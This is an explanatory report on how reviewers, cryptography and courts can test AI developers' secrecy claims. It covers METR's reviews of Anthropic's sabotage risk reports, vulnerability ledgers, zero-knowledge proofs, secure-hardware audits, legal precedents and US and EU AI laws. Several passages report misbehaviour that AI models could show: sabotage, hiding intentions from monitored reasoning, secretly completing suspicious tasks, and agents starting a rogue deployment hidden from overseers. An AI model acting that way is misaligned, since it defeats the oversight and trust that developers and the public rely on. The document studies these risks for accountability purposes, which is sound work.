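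### METR's review of a redacted report

In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It cut some passages from the public version and gave both the full and the redacted text to METR, the non-profit that later helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

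METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judges the cuts by four criteria:

1. Scope: what kinds of information Anthropic removed, and how much.
2. Justification: whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave publicly.
3. Balance: whether the cuts struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency.
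4. Materiality: whether any of the cuts mattered to METR's disagreements with Anthropic's claims.

The film assistant from earlier sections illustrates the last one. Suppose its developer writes, "The assistant revealed [redacted] of 50 endings, so the risk is low." If the missing number is 43, the cut is material, because a reader who saw the number would reject the conclusion. Cutting only the film titles would probably not be material. Readers need the reviewer most when a passage is both material and dangerous to publish.

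METR found that the cuts were fairly small. They covered how Anthropic filters its training data and trains its models, how the models differ across generations, and the status of some internal research. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each cut where it occurred, so readers can see which parts of the argument are complete.

Two of the omissions were material to Anthropic's argument, which relied partly on Opus 4 not being dramatically more capable than an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and on Opus 4.1 being similar to Opus 4. Anthropic had removed details that supported both comparisons, including an estimate of the growth in "effective compute" (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms). METR asked Anthropic to summarise what it had removed, and the final version included a statement that METR had received this estimate and some details of how Opus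 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the figures themselves.

This was a sensible compromise. METR could read the full text to check what Anthropic claimed and whether the claims supported the conclusion, but it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimate.

Anthropic gave two general reasons for its cuts, preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information, and METR agreed in its review that the missing material fell under them. But when METR explained why the balance was reasonable, it mentioned only that the details would plausibly help Anthropic's competitors. It weighed "this competitive interest" against transparency and didn't discuss what an attacker might gain. The review is therefore fairly good evidence that the cuts didn't hide a flaw in Anthropic's argument, but much weaker evidence that publishing the passages would have been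 dangerous.

### Errors that comparing two texts would miss

A reviewer who only compares a full text with its redacted version can't find what the developer left out of both or got wrong in both. METR found one such error by giving Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm. Several of the assumptions concerned the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to hide them, which would make its written reasoning a poor guide to what it will do.

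Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on this reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic found the evidence against its own answer and passed it on, so it doesn't seem to have been hiding anything.

METR also tried to guard against deliberate falsehoods. It asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's answers, so that anyone who recognized a falsehood could object. It also asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one employee, a volunteer, and found no substantial inconsistencies. One such interview is a weak test, but it would be harder for a company to lie if any of its employees might be asked about the same facts.

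Anthropic had its own staff review the report too. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) write in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that both reviews endorsed their risk estimate but doubted some of the arguments. They don't accept every criticism, and they think more time would have resolved some of the disagreements. They published the reviews anyway, so readers can compare the two sides.

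### What METR found in 2026

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) applies the same four criteria to a report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. This time Anthropic explained its five redactions in a footnote, attributing four to "intellectual property protection" and one to "public safety reasons".

METR checked these labels against the missing text. One of the four passages contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. METR would have labelled the fifth "public safety and operational security reasons", which suggests that the cut also protected Anthropic's own operations. METR concluded that publishing any of the passages in full would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, but that Anthropic could have released part of one with little downside. Labelling each cut separately is a clear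 improvement on the pilot, because readers can see that Anthropic gave safety as the reason for only one of the five.

But the labels cover only what Anthropic removed from a finished text. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions from METR in private, and METR did not assess whether the answers should have been public. Anthropic's public results had shown Opus 4.6 to be much better than earlier models at secretly completing a suspicious task during ordinary work. In one important answer, Anthropic told METR that this experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR published the correction, which left it slightly less worried about this ability but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected errors.

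In May 2026 METR published a more critical review. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions. Yet Anthropic's argument depended heavily on unpublished evidence, including the survey questions.

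The lowest answer an employee could give in Anthropic's survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 45% would have chosen the same answer. Five of the 16 employees at first chose a higher answer, and Anthropic followed up with them. Anthropic then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", because one of the five had never directly answered the question.

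METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of it automating any dangerous field. But it called Anthropic's published evidence inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen nothing else. Reporting only that METR agreed with Anthropic would be accurate but would leave out the main finding. The case also shows that a document without redactions may not contain all the evidence.

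For each of these two reports, METR published a review of the original text and another that took account of Anthropic's corrections. METR (2026) recommends reading the review of the original. Publishing both reviews is useful because otherwise a developer could fix its mistakes before publication and readers would never learn how reliable its first draft was.

In its Frontier Risk Report, the joint study of four companies mentioned in the previous section, METR wrote its own assessment instead of reviewing a company's argument. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusions that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission, and that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

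This approach makes it harder for a company to avoid an awkward subject by leaving it out of its own report. A reviewer who sees four companies' secrets can also notice when one withholds what another publishes. METR says its access let it set an upper bound on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. It still depended on the companies for some evidence, such as incidents they reported to it privately.

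### How independent is the reviewer?

METR could do these reviews because Anthropic invited it, but a company can also decide not to invite anyone. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report, but had not when thezvi (2026) discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. If a company can choose which reports an outsider sees, we learn little from the reviews about the other reports. A standing agreement to review every report would solve this problem, as would a law requiring audits.

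Payment is a smaller concern in METR's case. METR's *Featured Research* page states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it free access to their models. This work would be hard without that access, so METR has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack admitted that a similar concern influenced some of their drafting.

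The best reply is that METR has criticised Anthropic in public and kept its access. In February, Anthropic saw a draft of METR's Opus 4.6 review, which raised significant objections, and in March it began working with METR on the next review. But METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in all three reviews. We don't yet know what would happen if METR told the public that a model was too dangerous to use.

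Anthropic also had a general right to veto both 2026 reviews under a non-disclosure agreement, but it didn't use it. It checked the reviews for sensitive information before publication, and the only change was that METR reworded one minor criticism of the Opus 4.6 report to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic also allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so it would have been hard to suppress one without anybody noticing.

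METR rightly wants to limit Anthropic's control to redactions in future. A right to redact is enough to protect dangerous details. A veto adds only the power to suppress the reviewer's opinion, which no security reason requires. The reviewer should also be free to say where the developer redacted something and whether the redaction was material.

Finding reviewers with the right expertise is harder. Developers' security reasons for secrecy are strongest in biology and cybersecurity, and METR acknowledges that it lacks the relevant expertise in such fields. It didn't review the sections on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February report. A reviewer judging whether OpenAI was right to withhold its three biological threat scenarios would have to know what a competent attacker could already find in the scientific literature. METR's four criteria would still be useful, but someone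 else would have to apply them. UK AISI, which has tested biological safeguards, would be better placed to do this, although some companies may be reluctant to show a government everything.

Reviewers can also leak. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole one of its keys for using public AI models in March 2026 and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. METR (2026) also describes sorting information into six levels of confidentiality, with most of its staff unable to see information at the strictest level.

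The risk of leaks is a good reason to give reviewers as few dangerous details as possible, but not to refuse review. Reviewers could read the material on the company's premises, as the Hugging Face investigators did, and judge whether the developer described an exploit fairly without taking a working copy home. One METR researcher has spent weeks working inside Anthropic with access to its internal systems. Someone in that position can look for evidence that nobody thought to send, and doesn't need to keep copies elsewhere. But the company can withdraw this access, so the review still depends on its goodwill.

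### How a cryptographic commitment works

A cryptographic commitment is a published code that fixes the content of a secret document, so that anyone who later sees the document can check that nobody has changed it. The developer produces the code with a hash function, a public procedure that turns a text of any length into a short string of letters and digits. The same text always gives the same string, and even a tiny change to the text gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string, or to find a second text that gives the same string.

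Suppose red-teamers have broken the film assistant, and its developer wants to delay the result until it has fixed the flaw. It could proceed as follows:

1. It writes a short report: "The assistant revealed 43 of 50 endings."
2. It adds a long piece of random text to the end.
3. It puts the whole text through the hash function and publishes the resulting string, or hash, on 1 March.
4. In June, after the fix, it publishes the report and the random text.
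5. Anyone can put these through the same hash function and check that the result matches the hash from March.

If the developer had changed 43 to 13 in the meantime, the hashes would not match.

The random text in the second step prevents guessing. Without it, a rival could write the report with every number from 0 to 50, compute 51 hashes and see which one matched. If the random text has 128 binary digits, there are 51 × 2¹²⁸ possibilities, or about 1.7 × 10⁴⁰. A computer that tried a trillion of them every second would need over 10²⁰ years.

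When the developer opens the commitment, readers can confirm that this exact report existed by 1 March, but only if someone else kept a copy of the hash at the time. If the only evidence is a date on the developer's own website, readers have to trust the developer about the date.

The commitment doesn't show that the report is true. The developer could have committed to "3 of 50" in March, when the real number was 43, and the hash would still match in June. The commitment also doesn't show that the details were dangerous, since the same procedure works for harmless text.

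A matching hash doesn't show that the report is complete either. A dishonest developer could publish two hashes, one for a report with a figure of 43 and one for a report with a figure of 3, and reveal only the report that suits it. Readers could guard against this by counting the hashes and asking about any whose reports stay hidden. A developer that wants readers to trust its hashes should therefore state in advance what each one covers and when it will reveal the report.

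### Anthropic's ledger of hidden flaws

Anthropic has used commitments for software flaws found by its models. In its April 2026 post on Claude Mythos Preview, it published a hash for a Linux flaw that it promised to reveal after the flaw was fixed, and two more hashes for issues in closed-source software. It later set up a public ledger for flaws that Mythos Preview and other Claude models had found in open-source programs. The table shows how much the public could see on 2 November 2026, according to Anthropic (2026).

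| Group of findings | Number | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates the models produced | 37,966 | The total |
| Findings on the ledger | 7,349 | A hash and a date for each |
| Findings reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 | Also the status, discovery date and severity ratings |
| Opened findings that the dashboard lists with a public advisory | 98 | The program, the type of flaw and usually the full details |

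Anthropic has therefore opened at least 98 of the commitments on the ledger, or about 1.3%. The true number may be higher, because maintainers can fix a flaw without publishing an advisory. The dashboard doesn't give separate figures for Mythos Preview.

A low percentage isn't suspicious in itself. Anthropic knew of fixes for only 629 of the reported flaws, and opening the rest could help attackers. But the pace matters, because a commitment is useful only if the developer eventually opens it. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (June 2026), the security researcher Patrick Garrity counted 27 opened findings and ten that were still closed after Anthropic's own 90-day limit. He also found the policy confusing. Anthropic said in one place that it aimed to publish details after 90 days or when a fix came out, whichever was sooner, and in another that it would generally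 wait 45 days after a fix. It also allowed itself extensions. Garrity could count the overdue findings because the ledger showed that they existed.

Anyone can check an opened finding by downloading its text, computing the hash and comparing it with the ledger. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists what the text contains, including the program, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and a hash of the code that demonstrates it. The list doesn't mention random text. The omission probably doesn't matter here, because nobody could guess a long technical description word for word, but it would matter for a short statement like the one about 43 endings.

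The ledger shares some of the weaknesses of commitments in general. Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records, and warns that it can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first published it. Outsiders who want to prove a date should therefore rely on saved copies of the page. This could matter in disputes over who found a flaw first. VulnCheck, the company Garrity works for, counted 18 opened findings that the maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. A copy of Anthropic's hash saved before the fix came out would show that Anthropic hadn't copied the flaw from the fix.

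The number of hashes also differs from the number of distinct flaws. In November, Anthropic lowered its count of reported findings after discovering that many were duplicates. If it withdraws a finding before revealing its details, the public sees only the hash, the date and a note of the withdrawal. Anthropic promises never to remove a hash, so readers can count the withdrawals. But they can't tell whether a withdrawn finding was a duplicate, a false alarm or something else.

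Anthropic hired six outside security firms to check whether the flaws were real. They examined 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%), including flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings to maintainers without this check. Because the firms work for Anthropic, their independence is open to some of the same questions as METR's. But other experts can test the firms' judgement on each flaw that Anthropic makes public.

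### Proving that a flaw exists without describing it

Unlike a commitment, which reveals nothing useful until the developer opens it, a zero-knowledge proof can convince people of a fact immediately without revealing why it is true. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. His friend wants to prove that the colours differ without telling him which ball is which. He puts the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. She tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess and would be right half the time. Her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

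Cryptographers can do something similar for software flaws. Suppose a researcher knows an input that makes a program leak passwords. She translates the program's steps into a long list of equations that have a solution only if such an input exists. She then proves that she knows a solution without revealing it, so the program's maker can't dismiss her claim as a bluff. Attackers don't get the input, but they do learn that the program has a flaw of this kind, which may encourage them to look for it.

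Researchers have done this for real programs. In 2023, a tool called Cheesecloth produced proofs for well-known flaws in old versions of widely used software, including the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL. The main difficulty is the amount of computation, since every step the program takes adds more equations.

Such proofs are much harder to produce for large AI models, because a single answer takes a vast number of calculations. A 2024 system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had calculated its output correctly. Leading models are probably far larger, and a red-teaming campaign can involve hundreds of thousands of attempts. Later systems may be faster.

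Even a proof that was easy to produce would leave two problems. First, a proof about a jailbreak needs an exact definition of a harmful answer. A researcher could prove that a classifier scored the answer above 0.9, but not that the recipe in it would work in a laboratory. Second, the proof would show only that a jailbreak exists, which most people would assume anyway. Developers usually want to convince the public that a determined search found nothing serious. No single run of the model can prove that, because the next attempt might succeed.

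Zero-knowledge proofs would be more useful for success rates. A developer could commit to 50 test questions and a particular version of its model, then prove that the model had answered 43 of them. Readers would know that the figure was correct without seeing the questions, but they would still need a reviewer to tell them whether the questions were hard enough for the figure to be meaningful.

### Testing a model inside secure hardware

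Secure hardware can do something similar with fewer resources. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The processor can also sign a statement, called an attestation, that includes a hash of the program it ran.

Suppose an outside laboratory has written 50 dangerous biology questions that it doesn't want the developer to see, and the developer doesn't want the laboratory to have the model's weights. They first agree on a testing program. The developer sends the encrypted weights into the sealed area, and the laboratory sends in its encrypted questions. The program runs the questions through the model, marks the answers and releases only the score. Readers can use the attestation to check that the score came from the agreed program. If the program also publishes hashes of the weights and the questions, readers can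 check that neither side swapped them for others.

This method suits large models better than zero-knowledge proofs do, because the processor runs the calculations almost as it normally would. A 2025 prototype called Attestable Audits ran standard safety benchmarks on a Llama 3.1 model this way. But benchmarks with fixed questions are among the easier tests to automate. A human red-teamer looking for a new jailbreak needs to read the model's answers and change the attack, so the sealed area would have to reveal much more than a score.

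Readers must also trust the hardware. In 2025, researchers attached equipment to a server's memory and extracted secret keys from processors of this type, including keys for signing attestations. Someone with such a key could sign a false attestation. This risk is especially worrying in an audit, because the company being tested may own the building and the computers. Running the test in a data centre that neither side controls would reduce the risk.

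The developer could also test one model and release another. The hash of the weights helps only if the public can check that the released model has the same hash, which it can't do for a model that runs on the developer's own computers. The developer could run its public service on secure hardware too, but that would take far more hardware than one test.

### Using commitments to check the reviewer

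Cryptographic commitments could make human reviewers easier to trust. A developer that publishes a redacted report could include a separate hash for each missing passage, computed from the passage and its own random text. The reviewer would confirm that the hashes matched the passages and state publicly whether each passage was dangerous and whether it was material. Once the security reason for withholding a passage expired, the developer could publish it and its random text without revealing the other passages.

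For the Opus 4.6 report, this would have taken five hashes and added almost no work to the review. If Anthropic revealed the "public safety" passage in two years, anyone could check whether it was about safety and whether METR had been right to call its label incomplete. Expecting that check would give a developer a reason to label its cuts honestly and a reviewer a reason to be candid about them.

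The arrangement wouldn't work for a passage that stays dangerous indefinitely, such as instructions for making a virus. The developer could instead show such a passage to a second reviewer, chosen by someone else, who could use the hash to confirm that it was the same text the first reviewer had read.

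## How do courts and AI laws test security reasons for secrecy?

A judge can test a security reason for secrecy by reading the withheld material, by making the party withholding it justify each omission, or by deciding from the circumstances whether that party is probably right. New AI laws in three American states require developers to explain what they cut from published safety documents. But none requires an outsider to compare the explanation with the missing text until 2028, when Illinois's audits begin.

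### The secret accident report

On 6 October 1948, an American B-29 bomber took off to test secret electronic equipment. An engine caught fire and the plane crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing six of the nine crew and three of the four civilian observers. The observers' widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members.

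The Air Force refused, saying the plane had been on a highly secret mission. It offered to let the widows' lawyers question the survivors about anything that wasn't classified. The trial judge ordered the government to show him the documents so he could decide whether they contained secrets. When the government refused, he treated its negligence as proved and awarded damages, and an appeals court agreed.

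The U.S. Supreme Court, in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), reversed that decision without reading the report. Its test for such claims has four parts:

1. The head of the responsible department must formally claim the privilege after personally considering the matter.
2. The judge must decide whether there is a "reasonable danger" that disclosure would expose military secrets.
3. The more the other side needs the evidence, the further the judge should probe.
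4. If the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, no need for the evidence is great enough to override the privilege.

The Court said that judges could not leave control over evidence to "the caprice of executive officers". But if the circumstances alone satisfied a judge that there was a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets, he should not insist on seeing the document, even in private. The Court was satisfied because the plane had been testing secret equipment during a military build-up. It also doubted the widows' need for the document, since they had turned down the chance to question the survivors.

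The Court left a gap in its reasoning by not discussing whether the Air Force could redact the report. It expected the report to mention the secret equipment but saw nothing to suggest that the equipment had caused the crash, so the Air Force could probably have blacked out the references to it and handed over the rest. The Court did consider one narrower way to give the widows their evidence, the survivors' testimony.

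### What the report contained

The widows settled for 75% of the original award. In 2000, Judith Palya Loether, whose father died in the crash, learned online that the Air Force had declassified its accident records, and ordered those about the crash. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the records mentioned "secret electronic gear" without giving details and otherwise described the negligence that caused the accident. ABA Journal's *Problems and Genesis of State Secrets Privilege Detailed in Book* says the accident report contained no secrets.

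That is slightly too strong, because the report named the squadron that ran the project and said the mission needed a plane that could drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or above. These details might have interested a Soviet spy in 1948, but a clerk could have blacked them out in minutes.

The families asked the Supreme Court to reopen the case. It refused in 2003, so they sued in a lower court, arguing that the Air Force had obtained the settlement by fraud. In *Herring v. United States*, Judge Aldisert (2005) wrote for the appeals court that the families had to prove that an officer of the court had intentionally committed fraud directed at the court itself, and that the court had actually been deceived. Since the families were in effect alleging perjury, they also had to show that the Air Force's statements had no truthful interpretation.

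The case then depended on what "its" meant in the Air Force's objection to revealing the plane's confidential equipment and "its mission or information concerning its operation or performance". The families read "its" as referring to the equipment, but the report contained almost nothing about that equipment. The court thought "its" more naturally referred to the plane. On that reading, the Air Force had also claimed secrecy for the workings of the B-29, and the Air Force's statements could have been true.

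This decision doesn't show that the secrecy was justified, because the court was asking whether officials had lied, which is much harder to prove than exaggeration. Aldisert added in a footnote that judges can hardly know which seemingly trivial details would have interested a spy fifty years earlier. That is reasonable, but the same argument would justify withholding almost any military document, and it is as broad as OpenAI's phrase "potentially useful to attackers".

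The constitutional scholar Louis Fisher thinks the Supreme Court had at least two better options in 1953. The Court could have ruled for the widows or had a judge inspect the report privately, according to the summary of his book in the Federation of American Scientists' *In the Name of National Security*. Private inspection seems the better choice, because the government would have risked very little by showing the report to one judge, who would have seen how little it revealed about the equipment. By the time the families could read it themselves, the mistake was almost impossible to correct because courts were reluctant to reopen old cases.

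AI companies can't claim this privilege, because it belongs to the government. A company that is sued would normally ask for a protective order instead, which might let only the other side's lawyers and experts see its red-teaming results. Someone who sues an AI developer may therefore be able to test its security reasons for secrecy, even though the public can't.

### Private inspection and the Vaughn index

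The US Freedom of Information Act lets people request records from federal agencies and sue if an agency refuses. The person suing has to argue about a document that only the agency has read. American courts have two main ways to make up for this disadvantage.

One way courts test security reasons for secrecy is private inspection, which lawyers call *in camera* review. The judge reads the document without showing it to the person who requested it. In *EPA v. Mink* (1973), the Supreme Court held that the Freedom of Information Act did not let judges inspect properly classified records this way. Congress amended the Act the following year to allow it. Judges still often defer to officials about national security, and a judge reading alone may not know whether a paragraph about a virus comes from a textbook or would help someone make a weapon.

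The other is the Vaughn index, named after Robert Vaughn, a law professor who had asked the government for evaluations of how federal agencies managed their staff. The government claimed in general terms that the documents were exempt. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington objected that this left the requester unable to argue against the claim and the judge with a huge number of documents to sort through. It required agencies to list each item they were withholding and give a specific reason for it.

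Suppose the developer of the film assistant from earlier sections had to produce such an index for a redacted red-teaming report:

| Passage | What it contains | Reason for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The wording of a jailbreak | It will work until the developer installs a fix |
| 2 | The number of endings the assistant revealed | It could help attackers |
| 3 | The test questions | The developer plans to use them again |
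| 4 | The price of an outside classifier | The contract is confidential |

Readers can see that the second reason is weak without knowing the number, because a count doesn't explain how to get the assistant to produce an ending. They can also see that the first reason will expire and that the fourth is unrelated to security. A judge could accept the first and third reasons and read only the second passage. The index saves the judge work by showing which passages to read, and private inspection discourages the developer from describing its cuts dishonestly.

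An index can occasionally reveal the secret. An entry such as "instructions for stealing the model through the building's cooling system" would show an attacker where to start. American courts sometimes let agencies refuse even to confirm that a record exists. But few of the omissions described in earlier sections would need that protection, since a developer can usually write "an unpatched flaw in another company's product" without helping anyone find the flaw.

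Anthropic labeled each of its five cuts to the Opus 4.6 report, which amounted to a short Vaughn index. METR compared the labels with the removed text, much as a judge would. Unlike a judge, who can order an agency to release a passage, METR could only publish its opinion.

### Two courts and two security papers

European courts have also had to decide whether researchers may publish security flaws. In 2008, the chip maker NXP asked a court in Arnhem to stop Radboud University from publishing a paper on the Mifare Classic, a card chip. Researchers at the university had recovered the chip's secret cipher. In 2013, Volkswagen and others asked the High Court in London to stop a paper on Megamos Crypto, a chip in car keys that has to identify itself by radio before the engine will start. The paper's researchers had found ways to defeat this immobiliser. One of them, Flavio Garcia, had also worked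 on the Mifare paper.

The Dutch court allowed publication. It weighed the researchers' freedom of expression, and the public's interest in knowing about a flaw in such a widely used chip, against the harm NXP feared. The researchers had warned NXP and the Dutch government in March and planned to publish in October. The judge reasoned that any damage would come from selling a flawed chip, not from an article describing the flaw.

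That is a good answer to who was to blame, but it doesn't settle whether publication would increase the damage. A burglar may succeed both because a lock is bad and because someone told him how to open it. A better argument for the decision is that other researchers had already reconstructed much of the cipher, so stopping one paper would have protected the cards only briefly.

The English court took the risk to the public more seriously. The judge, Colin Birss, weighed the value of academic free speech against the security of millions of cars. He also considered how the researchers had learned the cipher, which they had extracted from a commercial program for programming car keys. He thought the program's makers had probably obtained the cipher improperly, and that the researchers should have realised this. Volkswagen's side was willing to accept a paper without the cipher, but the researchers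 wouldn't remove it. Birss granted a temporary injunction that stopped publication until a full trial.

The researchers argued that they had behaved responsibly because they had notified the chip's maker roughly nine months before the planned publication. Nine months is generous for software, but a car maker can't fix a key with an update and may need to replace both the key and the parts of the car that recognise it. But anyone could buy the program from which the researchers had extracted the cipher, and skilled criminals could have extracted it too. The injunction therefore protected owners mainly from thieves who could use a published attack but not devise one.

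After the Mifare ruling, the Radboud researchers presented their paper in October 2008. By early 2010, Transport for London was issuing Oyster cards with a different chip. The Dutch transport system was slower to change its cards, and in 2011 journalists showed that passengers could add credit to them with software from the internet. Publication may have encouraged both the replacement and the fraud, but its effect is hard to separate from that of similar work other researchers were publishing.

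After the two sides negotiated, the immobiliser paper appeared in August 2015 with only one sentence removed. The judge had to choose between the full paper and one without the cipher, so he can't be blamed for missing this compromise. But the final version suggests that the injunction covered much more than the dangerous part. The two-year delay may have given car makers time to change new models, but it did little for existing owners who didn't know about the flaw.

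In both cases, the companies and the researchers all knew the secret cipher, so each side could challenge the other's claims about the danger. Outsiders can rarely do this when an AI developer redacts its own report, because the only people who know what the redacted passage says usually work for the company that wants to hide it.

### What the AI laws let developers withhold

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on the most powerful AI models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The first, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), takes effect in January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, takes effect the same day, though some of its duties begin a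 year later.

Companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. The code's chapter on safety and security requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a full report on each of their most powerful models, and in some cases to publish a summary.

| Question | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
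| On what grounds may a developer redact? | Trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety, US national security, or other laws | Same as California | Same as California | To keep safeguards effective or protect sensitive commercial information |
| Must it state the reason? | Yes, as far as the reason itself allows | Same as California | Same as California | The code doesn't require it |
| Must it keep the full version? | Yes, for 5 years | Yes, for 5 years | Yes, for 5 years, and longer for audit reports | Yes, since the AI Office must have access |
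| Who may see the full version? | The redaction rule names nobody | The redaction rule names nobody | The auditor, from 2028 | The AI Office |
| How soon must it report an incident? | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after it determines, or has good reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after it has good reason to believe that one occurred | "Without undue delay"; under the code, first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
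| Are incident reports exempt from public-records requests? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not automatically |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The state laws allow redactions for trade secrets as readily as for security, so a developer gains nothing by describing a commercial secret as a security risk. But an embarrassing test result may be neither a trade secret nor dangerous to disclose, which gives the developer a reason to interpret one of the permitted grounds too broadly. "Public safety" is probably the easiest to misuse this way because the laws don't define it.

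The requirement to state a reason is like a Vaughn index, though less strict. A developer must describe the "character and justification" of a redaction, but the laws don't say how specific the description has to be. The developer could write "public safety" beside a missing paragraph and claim to have complied. A regulator could ask for more, such as whether the paragraph describes a working attack and when the developer expects the danger to pass.

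The bigger gap is that developers can leave things out without redacting anything. SB 53 requires large developers to publish only summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. If OpenAI's summary leaves out how many new jailbreaks its searches found, OpenAI has no redaction to justify. The requirement to keep the full version for five years also covers only what the developer redacts. The New York and Illinois laws have the same gap.

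Five years may also be too short. The Waycross families found the accident report because the Air Force had kept it for more than half a century. Few redactions in an AI report will stay sensitive that long, but a developer could reasonably withhold a biological finding for more than five years and then legally destroy the passage. Nobody could then read it to check whether the finding had really been dangerous.

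### Who can overrule a redaction?

No official in the three states has explicit power to order a developer to restore a redacted passage. The most direct way to challenge a redaction is for the state's attorney general to sue. A redaction must be "necessary" to protect one of the listed interests, so the attorney general could argue that an unnecessary one makes the whole document unlawful. Under California's SB 53, a judge could then fine the developer up to $1 million. But the law provides only for a fine, so the developer might lose the case and still keep the passage secret.

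The attorney general would also need some reason to suspect the redaction, which an employee might provide. SB 53 and the Illinois law protect staff who work on the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation of the law to the attorney general, and an unnecessary redaction would be a violation. A covered employee who had read the full report could therefore tell the attorney general that a passage marked "public safety" contained only a bad test score, but this protection doesn't cover telling a journalist.

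The laws also forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. A developer that invented a security reason to hide a serious danger might violate this rule, but one that only exaggerated a reason probably wouldn't, because the laws excuse statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The families in the Reynolds case faced a similar problem when they had to prove that officials had lied.

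In California and Illinois, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and the Illinois law expressly creates no private right to sue. Illinois allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. BillTrack50 gives the same amounts for New York, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives a limit of $1 million per violation. OpenAI's revenue exceeded $20 billion in 2025, so even $3 million is less than it earned in two hours. A fine this small might not persuade such a company to publish something it badly wanted to hide, although a public lawsuit would be embarrassing.

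New York may be able to strengthen its rules without a new law. The state puts an office in its Department of Financial Services in charge of them, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the regulator may consider further reporting or publication requirements. The regulator could start by requiring a separate entry for each redaction and asking to see a sample of the redacted text.

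The EU gives its regulator more information. The AI Office receives the full model report, except for anything that national security laws require the company to remove, so it can compare the public summary with the original. The European Commission, which includes the Office, can demand documents and, since August 2026, fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But officials must keep trade secrets and other information confidential, and the code contains no procedure for overruling a cut in the public summary. The public also learns less about each redaction than it would in California.

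### The Illinois audits

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) points out. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, a July 2025 version of the bill would have required annual audits from 2030, but the final law doesn't. New York's lawmakers also dropped an audit requirement from their bill.

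From January 2028, each large developer in Illinois (one with annual revenue above $500 million) must hire an outside auditor every year. The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it published under the law. It can require the auditor to read secret material on its premises, and can forbid copying and note-taking.

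The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on safety documents, including the rule that redactions be necessary. It could therefore report that a passage redacted for "public safety" was really a trade secret or merely embarrassing. But the law doesn't specifically ask for this, so an auditor could check only procedures and never look closely at a redaction. Illinois could fix that by asking auditors to judge each redaction by METR's four criteria, especially whether the redacted information was material.

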